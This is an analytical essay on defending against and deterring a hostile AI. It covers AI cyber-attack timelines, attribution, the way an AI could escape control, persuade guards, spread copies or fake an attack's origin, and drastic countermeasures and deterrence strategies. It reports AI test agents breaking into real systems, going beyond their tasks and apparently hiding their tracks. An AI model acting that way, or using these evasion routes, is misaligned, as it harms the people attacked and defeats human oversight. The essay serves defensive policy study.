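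The gap gives a defender who can use the best closed model time to prepare. The defender can search its own systems for weaknesses with a better tool than most attackers have, and repair what it finds before they catch up. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a gap of 4 to 7 months means the defender's model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the attackers' can.

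But the defender has to finish the repairs within that time. If the gap is four months, a defender that spends three months searching and three installing repairs is too slow. Once the new open-weight model is released, nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that NCSC expects open-weight models about as good at cyber attack as Astra to appear during 2027. They may also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt on one of its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

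This kind of lead protects people only against attackers with older models. If the rival were a misaligned AI, it might itself be the best model, and people would be unwise to use it to search for flaws in their defences. They might trust only older or weaker systems, and then the rival would have the lead.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

AISI says defenders have reported big advances in using recent models to find software flaws. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic put more than $100 million into an initiative to secure the world's most critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. Searching for flaws with AI could bring defenders closer to the full coverage that protects them in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model.

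That model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds, which real organisations often don't do. If defenders find 90 of a program's 100 flaws, repairing all 90 leaves 10, but repairing only half of them leaves 55. A better search can't make up for this, because even if they found all 100 flaws, repairing half would leave 50 open.

How quickly a defender repairs flaws matters as much as the share of flaws it repairs. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. If the attacker needs 20 days to work out how to use it and the defender needs 30 days to repair it, the attacker has 10 days to strike. An attacker with an AI that does the work in one day has 29 days. If the defender can repair the flaw in 12 hours, neither attacker has time to strike. This is presumably why NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

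Faster repair also reduces how often a network has a known, unrepaired flaw. Suppose that serious flaws turn up at random, twice a month on average. If each takes 30 days to repair, at least one is open 86% of the time, compared with about 3% if each takes 12 hours. A defender could therefore become much safer without finding more flaws, but only by installing repairs quickly, which can mean interrupting a service in use.

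Many successful attacks don't use unknown flaws. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of real accounts. The article also gives NCSC figures for the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed the NCSC's help and 80 were classed as nationally significant. These numbers cover all cyber attacks, not just those that used AI.

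AI attacks so far seem to rely on weaknesses that defenders already know about. The NCSC has recorded several intrusions since September that involved autonomous attack tools, and says the attackers used old weaknesses such as poor passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The tools could find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. This helps defenders in one way, because they know how to fix these problems, but many have known for years and still haven't fixed them. Organisations that survived because nobody had bothered to attack them can't rely on that when attacks take so little effort.

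Epoch AI also reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests but didn't cause a catastrophe when it was released. This is some evidence that test scores overstate the danger, but not strong evidence, because the public version of a model has safeguards that AISI's test version may lack, and attackers need time to learn to use a new tool. The Jakarta Post reports that by December, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days.

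### Why slow attribution weakens punishment

Repairing flaws works even against an unidentified attacker, but punishment requires knowing who attacked. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that identifying an attacker can be slow even when the attacker isn't an enemy.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source about a week after the attack ended. In August, OpenAI learned of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of its cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access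 and began monitoring the tests as they ran.

The organisations in these cases were running the agents themselves, and they eventually reported what had happened. A hostile AI wouldn't report itself, and it might tamper with the records. But an organisation that isn't expecting an attack from its own test may take longer to notice one than an organisation watching for a known enemy. The incidents show that such delays happen, but they don't show how long the delays would be in a war.

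The effect of uncertain attribution is easy to add to the attack rule. Let c be the attacker's own costs, L the loss that the victim would inflict in return, and q the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker. The attack pays when

p × V > c + q × L

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success, success is worth 100 to the attacker, mounting the attack uses resources worth 5, and retaliation would cause the attacker a loss of 200. If the victim is sure to identify the attacker, the attacker expects to gain 90 and lose 205, so the threat of retaliation works. If the chance of identification is 40%, the expected loss is only 85, and the attack is worthwhile. To deter it, the victim needs at least a 42.5% chance of identifying the attacker, or a larger threat.

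Delay in identifying the attacker also reduces L, the loss that retaliation would inflict. An attacker that has weeks before anyone suspects it can spend what it took, hide, or copy itself to other machines. If retaliation would then inflict a loss of only 80, the attacker gains more than it loses, even if the victim is certain to identify it eventually. A victim that suspects someone but isn't sure may also hesitate, which makes its threat to retaliate less credible.

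Blaming the wrong party can also weaken deterrence, because a rival gains less from restraint if it may be punished anyway. Suppose a rival that holds back still has a chance r of being punished for someone else's attack. Attacking then raises its expected punishment by only (q − r) × L. In the same example, with q = 0.6 and r = 0, attacking adds 120 to the expected punishment and the rival is deterred. With r = 0.2, attacking adds only 80. The attacker's own costs bring the total to 85, so the rival does better to attack. Retaliating quickly on weak evidence can therefore undermine deterrence.

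With AI agents, it may also be unclear whom to punish. Fining a company whose agents broke into a network gives the company a reason to supervise them better. The fine deters the agents themselves only if they care what happens to the company or the company responds in a way they want to avoid.

### Persuading the defenders

Secure software doesn't help if an AI can win over the people in charge of it, such as guards at a data centre or officials deciding whether to shut one down. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. The preprint, released in June with a follow-up added later, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

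In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation about something else. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

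Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at about the debaters' speed and length, which cut its messages from about 294 words to 55 and made people wait about a minute and a half for each one.

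Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came mostly from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and people were bad at noticing which claims were false.

In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI increased them by 21.3 pence. So the effect extends to what people do as well as what they say they think, although giving away part of £1 is a very small sacrifice.

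Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to people to wear down a population's will to resist over a long campaign. The fading matters much less for persuading a guard, because the AI has to succeed only once.

None of these people had a duty to refuse, and none were dealing with an enemy. Changing someone's view of a policy by a few points is much easier than getting a trained guard to betray his own side. But an AI can talk to every guard at once. If each of 1,000 guards has an independent 0.1% chance of giving in, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Requiring two people to agree before anyone opens the gate would help a lot. If an AI has an independent 1% chance of persuading each of two particular guards,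 it has only a 0.01% chance of persuading both.

Another precaution, suggested by the experiment with the slowed AI, is to limit how much and how fast an untrusted AI can write to the people guarding it. This would reduce its influence without removing it, since the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

### Breaking in and holding on

No AI system in these tests and incidents was trying to seize resources and hold them against organised resistance. On Zero Energy, for example, a run ended once the model gained control of the research part of the network, so the model didn't have to stay there while a security team looked for it.

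For a spy or a thief, getting in briefly may be enough, because a stolen copy of a file is still useful after the owner has locked the door. An AI that wanted the machines themselves, to run on them or to control a power station, would have to keep them. Suppose that each day it captures a fraction a of the machines it doesn't hold, and the defenders recover a fraction h of those it does. The share it holds settles at

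a / (a + h)

If an attacking AI captures 5% of the defenders' machines each day and the defenders recover 20% of the captured ones, it ends up with a fifth of all the machines. If it improves and captures 20% a day, it ends up with half. AISI's tests provide some evidence about the capture rate, at least when nobody is defending, but none about the recovery rate, which depends on how quickly people notice an intrusion, whether they have clean backups, and whether they can manage without the machines in the meantime.

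Defenders usually control the buildings and the electricity supply, so they can switch off a machine that they can't recover. This gives them an advantage that they lack when an attacker only wants to copy something. It is uncertain how far they could go, because hospitals, banks and water companies need many of the same machines, and emergency measures against a hostile AI could seriously harm the people they were meant to protect.

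## Assessments of how a hostile AI could be stopped by force

Defenders can switch off a machine that a hostile AI has taken over if they know where it is, but an AI that had copied itself to machines all over the world would be much harder to stop. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, considers three drastic ways to stop such an AI: a nuclear pulse that damages electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and other AIs that hunt the hostile one. He chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumes that the AI can keep running without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain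 with it.

### Three ways to attack an AI that has spread

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends sudden high voltages through wires below. The aim would be to destroy the AI's hardware, or at least the power grid that supplies it. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

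An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would do enormous harm to people, because they depend on the same power grids and communications as the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The damage to the AI is very uncertain, and Vermeer thinks nobody could measure it without setting off a real pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's strength to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. The long wires of a power grid are more exposed, so the attack might do more damage to hospitals and water supplies than to the AI's computers. If the AI then recovered from backups, the attack would have disabled equipment that people needed to fight it.

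An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating the ones it had. Vermeer considers three targets:

- The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks like the easiest. Twelve organisations run its top level, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But the directory mainly saves people from remembering numbers, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
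- Stopping the system that routes traffic between networks would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Physically disconnecting the networks would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Traffic would slow down but wouldn't stop.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and many industrial plants. It also wouldn't remove any copies of the AI, so people would have to find and delete them offline.

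The last option is to release AI tools built to fight the hostile AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs, and hunter-killer AIs, which would find and delete its copies. In principle these tools could follow the AI anywhere, and they would do less direct damage to society than the other options. But they might also get out of control. Their builders could include an off switch, but the hostile AI might find and use it. Nobody knows whether a tool that stayed under human control could beat an AI without such limits. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative.

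Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, starting with AI tools to hunt the hostile AI, then an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But the layers could interfere with each other. A shutdown would stop the AI tools from following the hostile AI to new machines, and a pulse might destroy the data centres the tools ran on. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread worldwide. He recommends preventing such a crisis, and agreeing plans with other countries beforehand so that governments could take quick local action instead.

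### Whether an AI would believe the threat

These measures can deter an AI only if it expects people to use them. Suppose that people would lose D if they did nothing and H from the measure itself, and that the measure has a chance s of stopping the AI. Using it makes sense only if

s × D > H

With D = 100, H = 60 and s = 0.5, people would save 50 on average and lose 60, so an AI could reasonably expect them not to carry out the threat. The threat is more believable when the alternative is extinction, because D is then far larger than anything else people could lose. But people would have to recognise the danger in time. An AI that took a little at a time could keep D too small at each step to justify a drastic response.

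Reducing H is one way to make the threat more believable. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends preparing supplies of food and medicine, as well as backup power, so that a country could survive an emergency shutdown. Leaders would then be more willing to order one, and an AI planning a takeover would be less sure of succeeding. In the example, preparations that cut H from 60 to 30 make the shutdown worthwhile.

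Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. While people control all five, they have a good chance of stopping it. If the AI gets its own power stations and well-protected hardware, the chance that a shutdown works, s, might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The shutdown would then save only 20 at a loss of 30, and the threat would once again not be believable. The threat is therefore strongest early on, when people may have little evidence that the AI is hostile.

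A shutdown is also hard to end safely. Gruetzemacher points out that if people restore power and networks before they have removed the AI, the original problem returns. The AI might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices. These can stay hidden much longer than a city can go without electricity, and every extra week of searching adds to H.

A believable threat also requires someone with the authority to carry it out. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They add that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects the danger. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. (The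 Future Society works on emergency planning, so it has an interest in saying this, but it would be easy to disprove.)

### What officials did in a simulated AI attack

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. A total of fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

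Each run lasted two hours. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers, and a RAND facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

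The discussion centred on who was behind the attack, because the responses to different culprits conflicted. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so an AI that understood this could gain a lot of time by making its attack look Chinese.

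Participants did find a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. For the longer term, they recommended:

- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI and trace an attack, probably with help from AI companies
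- backup systems for essentials such as food, finance and health care
- a detailed response plan, including ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything
- communications that an AI couldn't compromise
- a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some participants thought the public should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

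The exercise is good evidence that officials would lack plans and tools they wanted, because those gaps don't depend on what the AI does. It is much weaker evidence about who would win. Many participants thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible, but the scenario had already given it control of systems around the world, and no real AI was playing against them.

The focus on attribution also comes partly from the exercise's design, since RAND withheld the culprit's identity and asked participants how to respond to the uncertainty. Slow attribution was again a main finding in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven later games about foreign attempts to exploit unrest over AI, but that scenario also mixed several kinds of attack that were hard to tell apart. The weeks that OpenAI and others took to trace real intrusions in 2026 are better evidence that attribution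 can be slow. The earlier exercise adds a reason why the delay could be so harmful.

RAND has since compiled the results of 26 games based on five other scenarios. More games can reveal more problems and ideas, but they can't measure an AI's chance of success. A game's results depend on what its designers and players can imagine, which is a serious limit when the opponent is supposed to be more intelligent than they are.

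### Safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits

Vermeer is more hopeful about defences that people build before a crisis. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest basing them on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics, and it can't solve problems that require information it doesn't have.

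In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, send a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add more protection. They move their secret keys off networked computers, shield their equipment to block radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length that they never use again.

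A small example shows why intelligence can't break a one-time pad. Suppose Alice shifts each letter of a three-letter message by its own random amount. There are 26³, or 17,576, possible keys, all equally likely. If AIvan intercepts the letters XQJ, exactly one key turns them into YES, one into RUN, and one into each of the other three-letter combinations. AIvan could try every key and still learn nothing except the length of the message. This holds only if the key is truly random and stays secret.

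AIvan's best chance is therefore to get the key from someone who has it. As with the guards at the gate, Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to act together, which also creates more chances to detect the AI. But this helps much less if one trick can work on all of them. If a single forged order has a 1% chance of fooling everyone, the AI succeeds at least 1% of the time, however many people are involved.

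An off switch is harder for an AI to block if any one of several people can use it alone. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of two people not to press the switch. If both have to press it, the AI needs to persuade only one of them, and it prevents the shutdown about 2% of the time. If either can press it alone, the AI has to persuade both, which happens 0.01% of the time. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes giving several parties their own switches, though this would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely. According to the post, switches are likely to be useful mainly against AIs of roughly human ability, since a superintelligence could probably stop people from using them.

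Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to use up some of the attacker's time and resources and give people another chance to notice the attack. They don't claim that any defence would be perfect. Gruetzemacher takes up the idea and suggests hardware that accepts only authorised commands, and physical switches that let people shut off energy supplies quickly. He thinks such measures could let people regain control, though with heavy losses, in some situations where they otherwise never could.

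*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND proposal, agrees with the aim but doubts that the safeguards are strong enough. People have already beaten several of them. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached machines in an Iranian nuclear facility that had no internet connection. The commentary also argues that if AI improves quickly, people may not have the years they need to test and improve their defences. They would also have many things to protect, including weapons, water, food, power stations and driverless cars, and an AI might invent a weapon that none of the defences were designed to stop.

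The failures of past safeguards show that people often use them badly, but not that the underlying limits are false; Stuxnet, for example, didn't break any law of physics. The objection about scale is stronger. A one-time pad protects a message, but a power station has to take deliveries, accept repairs and respond to changing demand, each of which gives an attacker a possible way in. Encryption can prove that a command came from an authorised operator, but not that the operator is right to give it. People would probably do better to protect a few vital systems very well, including the means of shutting AIs down, than to try to secure everything.

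The commentary still argues that the work is worthwhile, because defences that stopped an AI from doing harm would work no matter who had built it. Safety training can't offer that, since anyone can remove it from an open-weight model. The commentary's suggestions are modest: giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and vital infrastructure, requiring more people to approve risky actions, and tracking how persuasive AI systems are becoming.

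Expert judgement deserves more weight on the parts of this debate that can be measured. Engineers can count undersea cables and measure how well a building blocks a pulse, but nobody can test whether a superintelligence would find a way round a safeguard. Even short-term forecasts by specialists can be wrong. AISI, for example, wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network. The experts quoted here also aren't independent of one another. Vermeer helped to write the report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper on countermeasures before publication. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if they had worked separately.

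### AI on the defenders' side

People could use AI of their own to fight a hostile AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, most cybersecurity professionals think that using AI to fight rogue AI is the only answer to harmful uses of open-weight models. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue more broadly, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, that the contest to consider is between a hostile AI and people with powerful AI tools.

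Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge or writing a program is a short-term goal, because people can check the result when it is finished. Running a country or taking over the world requires planning over years, among many people whose behaviour is hard to predict. They expect AI to be far better than people at short-term tasks but to have little advantage in long-term planning. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

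Barak and Edelman give several reasons. Small errors build up in a forecast, so beyond some point even a much better forecaster does hardly better than a simple rule of thumb. Swedish data also show that the heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on an army test of cognitive ability, while doctors scored 1.2 above. They take this as evidence that long-term decisions depend less on that kind of ability. Training an AI on long tasks is also hard when feedback comes only at the end. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time.

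The argument about forecasting is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan every detail of a takeover years ahead, but it may not need to, because an AI that reacts faster than people can change its plan whenever something unexpected happens. The Swedish data are weak evidence about an intelligence far outside the human range, and companies choose their leaders for many other qualities, which an AI might also have. Later developments have weakened the training argument most. Barak and Edelman were writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and AISI has since found that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every few months, though those tasks still take experts hours rather than years. One reader adds that an AI needs only one plan that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists.

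Even if they are right about planning, people are safe only if their tools are reliable, nearly as capable as the hostile AI, and not on its side. The contest success function shows how much each condition could matter. Suppose the hostile AI has 100 units of effective effort, people have 1 unit without AI, and their tools add another 80. With no advantage for either side and m = 1, people's chance of winning is:

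| People's AI tools | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| All work as intended | 45% |
| Half stop working | 29% |
| Half change sides | 23% |
| All work, but are only a tenth as capable | 8% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why good tools could make a big difference and weak ones wouldn't. The gap in ability matters even more when the contest is more decisive. At m = 2, people with tools a tenth as capable would win less than 1% of the time.

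The defenders' tools might have hidden flaws like KataGo's, so making them reliable is partly a security problem. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write far more software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. That would remove many of the flaws that attackers use, though a proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

Vermeer thinks the restrictions that keep a hunter-killer AI under control might also make it too weak to defeat a hostile AI. But the hunter-killer could have whole data centres to itself, while the hostile AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. If the restrictions made each hunter-killer half as effective, running twice as many might make up for it. This advantage in computing power would disappear once the hostile AI had data centres of its own.

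Loyalty may be the hardest condition to check. Karnofsky's worry that AIs might side with each other has become easier to take seriously since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sanger and Volz write in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. But these agents were all on the same side from the start, which is different from a defender's AI joining the enemy. Barak and Edelman's short-term tools would have less reason to change sides, because they would have no long-term goals that a hostile AI could offer to advance. But Barak and Edelman admit that training an AI only on short tasks might accidentally give it long-term goals. People could test for such goals beforehand, but an AI waiting for a good moment to change sides would try to pass the tests.

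## Whether a weaker state could deter a rival with far better AI

A few weak states already deter much stronger ones with nuclear weapons, but nobody has yet had to deter a hostile AI. If one country's AI became far better than everyone else's, that lead might test nuclear deterrence between states before anyone has to deter a hostile AI.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon uses North Korea as an example of a weak state that can deter much stronger ones. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny next to any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. To deter one now, it needs only a second-strike capability,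 which for North Korea could mean a few warheads that can survive an attack and still reach a city.

The rule for cyber attacks that risk retaliation also shows why a few warheads are enough. With s, the chance that nuclear retaliation gets through, in place of the chance of identifying the attacker, invading pays when

p × V > c + s × L

Suppose the invader has a 99% chance of winning, values the country at 100, and would lose 20 in the fighting. Without nuclear weapons, invading has an expected gain of 79. If nuclear retaliation would make the invader lose 10,000, it is deterred once the chance of retaliation, s, is above 0.79%. A bigger army hardly changes this threshold, because even if victory were certain and involved no losses, a 1% chance of retaliation would cancel the whole gain.

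The threat is believable because a government that is about to fall has little left to lose. It is much less believable over a disputed island. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the side with more tanks. (North Korea isn't a pure example, since its ordinary missiles can also do terrible damage to Seoul.)

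### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines at once, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that this is nearly impossible today, because attackers don't know where all the launchers and submarines are and can't hit the silos quickly and accurately enough, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI could make hidden weapons much easier to find, and autonomous weapons could then knock them and their command posts out very quickly.

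The best reason to doubt that a weaker state could deter a rival with far better AI is how quickly the rival might invent new technology. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If a rival's AI found a way to track submarines within a year or two, nobody could replace a fleet in time.

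Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, because thousands of things would have to go right together and nobody could rehearse it. If a state has 30 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 74% chance of destroying them all. In the earlier example, the attacker can't accept more than a 0.79% chance of retaliation, so it would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each weapon. It would also have to trust that estimate without having tested it against a real enemy.

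This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A discovery that revealed every submarine at once would break that assumption, so a state is safer with several kinds of weapon than with many of one kind. Fearon describes some unusual options, including missile submarines in large inland lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow, and nuclear devices hidden in advance on the seabed or inside the rival's territory. These might work, but they also seem prone to accidents, and they are easier for Russia or China than for a small country with few launchers and no large lake. His argument is strongest for large, varied arsenals, so it is weaker for North Korea, whose arsenal is neither large nor varied.

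AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". He and Fearon also argue that combining data from huge numbers of sensors may be too hard for any computer if the defender adds enough decoys.

Decoys matter even more for missile defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a formula for how many missiles get past interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and a small state fires 30 warheads at a rival with 360 interceptors, or 12 for each warhead. On average, 0.007 warheads get through, which is just low enough to make the invasion in the earlier example worthwhile. If the small state adds nine decoys for each warhead and the defender can't tell them apart, the defender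 has only 1.2 interceptors for each object, and about 13 warheads get through. An AI that could pick out the real warheads would bring the number back down to 0.007. A small arsenal's deterrent value may therefore depend heavily on whether its decoys fool the rival's AI.

Even a perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop every bomb. Fearon notes that smugglers get large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and that a state could try the same with small nuclear devices. Missiles can also take paths chosen at random, and no AI can predict a random choice it hasn't seen.

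The third danger is that an attack on the command system could disable all the weapons at once. Fearon and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* both recommend air-gapping the system, or keeping it physically disconnected from outside networks. Fearon adds that commanders can use printed tables of random codes, similar to a one-time pad. A cyber attack on the command system would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner repaired the system. IAPS also considers tiny drones that block the launch mechanisms, and expects that this could still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

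Air gaps have failed before, as Stuxnet showed, and people still have to pass on the orders. Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command. He finds such powers fanciful, and says people can't usefully discuss policy if they assume an AI could have any ability the laws of physics permit. That's a fair complaint about how people argue, but a superintelligence might have abilities that nobody can describe in advance, and the difficulty of discussing them isn't evidence against them.

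### Fear of losing the deterrent

A weaker state might act on a mistaken belief that its weapons are no longer safe. In the RAND volume that contains Fearon's chapter, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can really do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

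A state could instead let a machine launch its missiles automatically after an attack, so that killing its leaders or cutting their communications would not prevent retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and says the idea might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental launch more likely. A system with a 1% chance each year of firing by mistake would have about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years. A rival with better AI might also be able to trick the system or switch it off.

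Nuclear weapons also don't protect a state against a rival that doesn't need to invade. Fearon expects AI's worst effects on security to come from helping small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and from propaganda that leaves people unable to trust each other or their government. A state can't credibly threaten to destroy a city over anonymous propaganda, and it may not know who is responsible.

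### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that doubts its weapons will stay safe from a rival's future AI could try to stop the rival from building it. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed such a strategy, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state tries to gain sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

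The threat rises in steps:

1. Rivals watch each other's chips, data centres and researchers, mostly through espionage.
2. If a project looks dangerous, they sabotage it covertly, for example by spoiling the training of a model.
3. If that fails, they attack it openly through computer networks.
4. Next come physical strikes on the data centres.
5. Finally, they threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

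The steps give the rival several chances to back down. The proposal also includes talks about where the limits lie, inspections, and data centres built far from cities so that a strike needn't kill civilians. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that today's AI projects are easy targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

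The weaker side has to make this threat early, while its hackers can still get into the rival's networks and its missiles can still reach the data centres. A superintelligence could presumably repair the networks and help shoot down the missiles. MAIM rests on the same reasoning as preventive war, but the attack would target the source of the rival's growing power rather than the whole country. It should therefore be less destructive, provided the attack stays limited to that target.

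For Hendrycks and Khoja, the trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the work of designing better AIs. They say that, by most projections, this process would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it might take only days or weeks. A government that needs two months to confirm what is happening and another month to act would have plenty of time to respond to a recursion that lasts a year, but not to one that lasts six weeks.

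### Objections to MAIM

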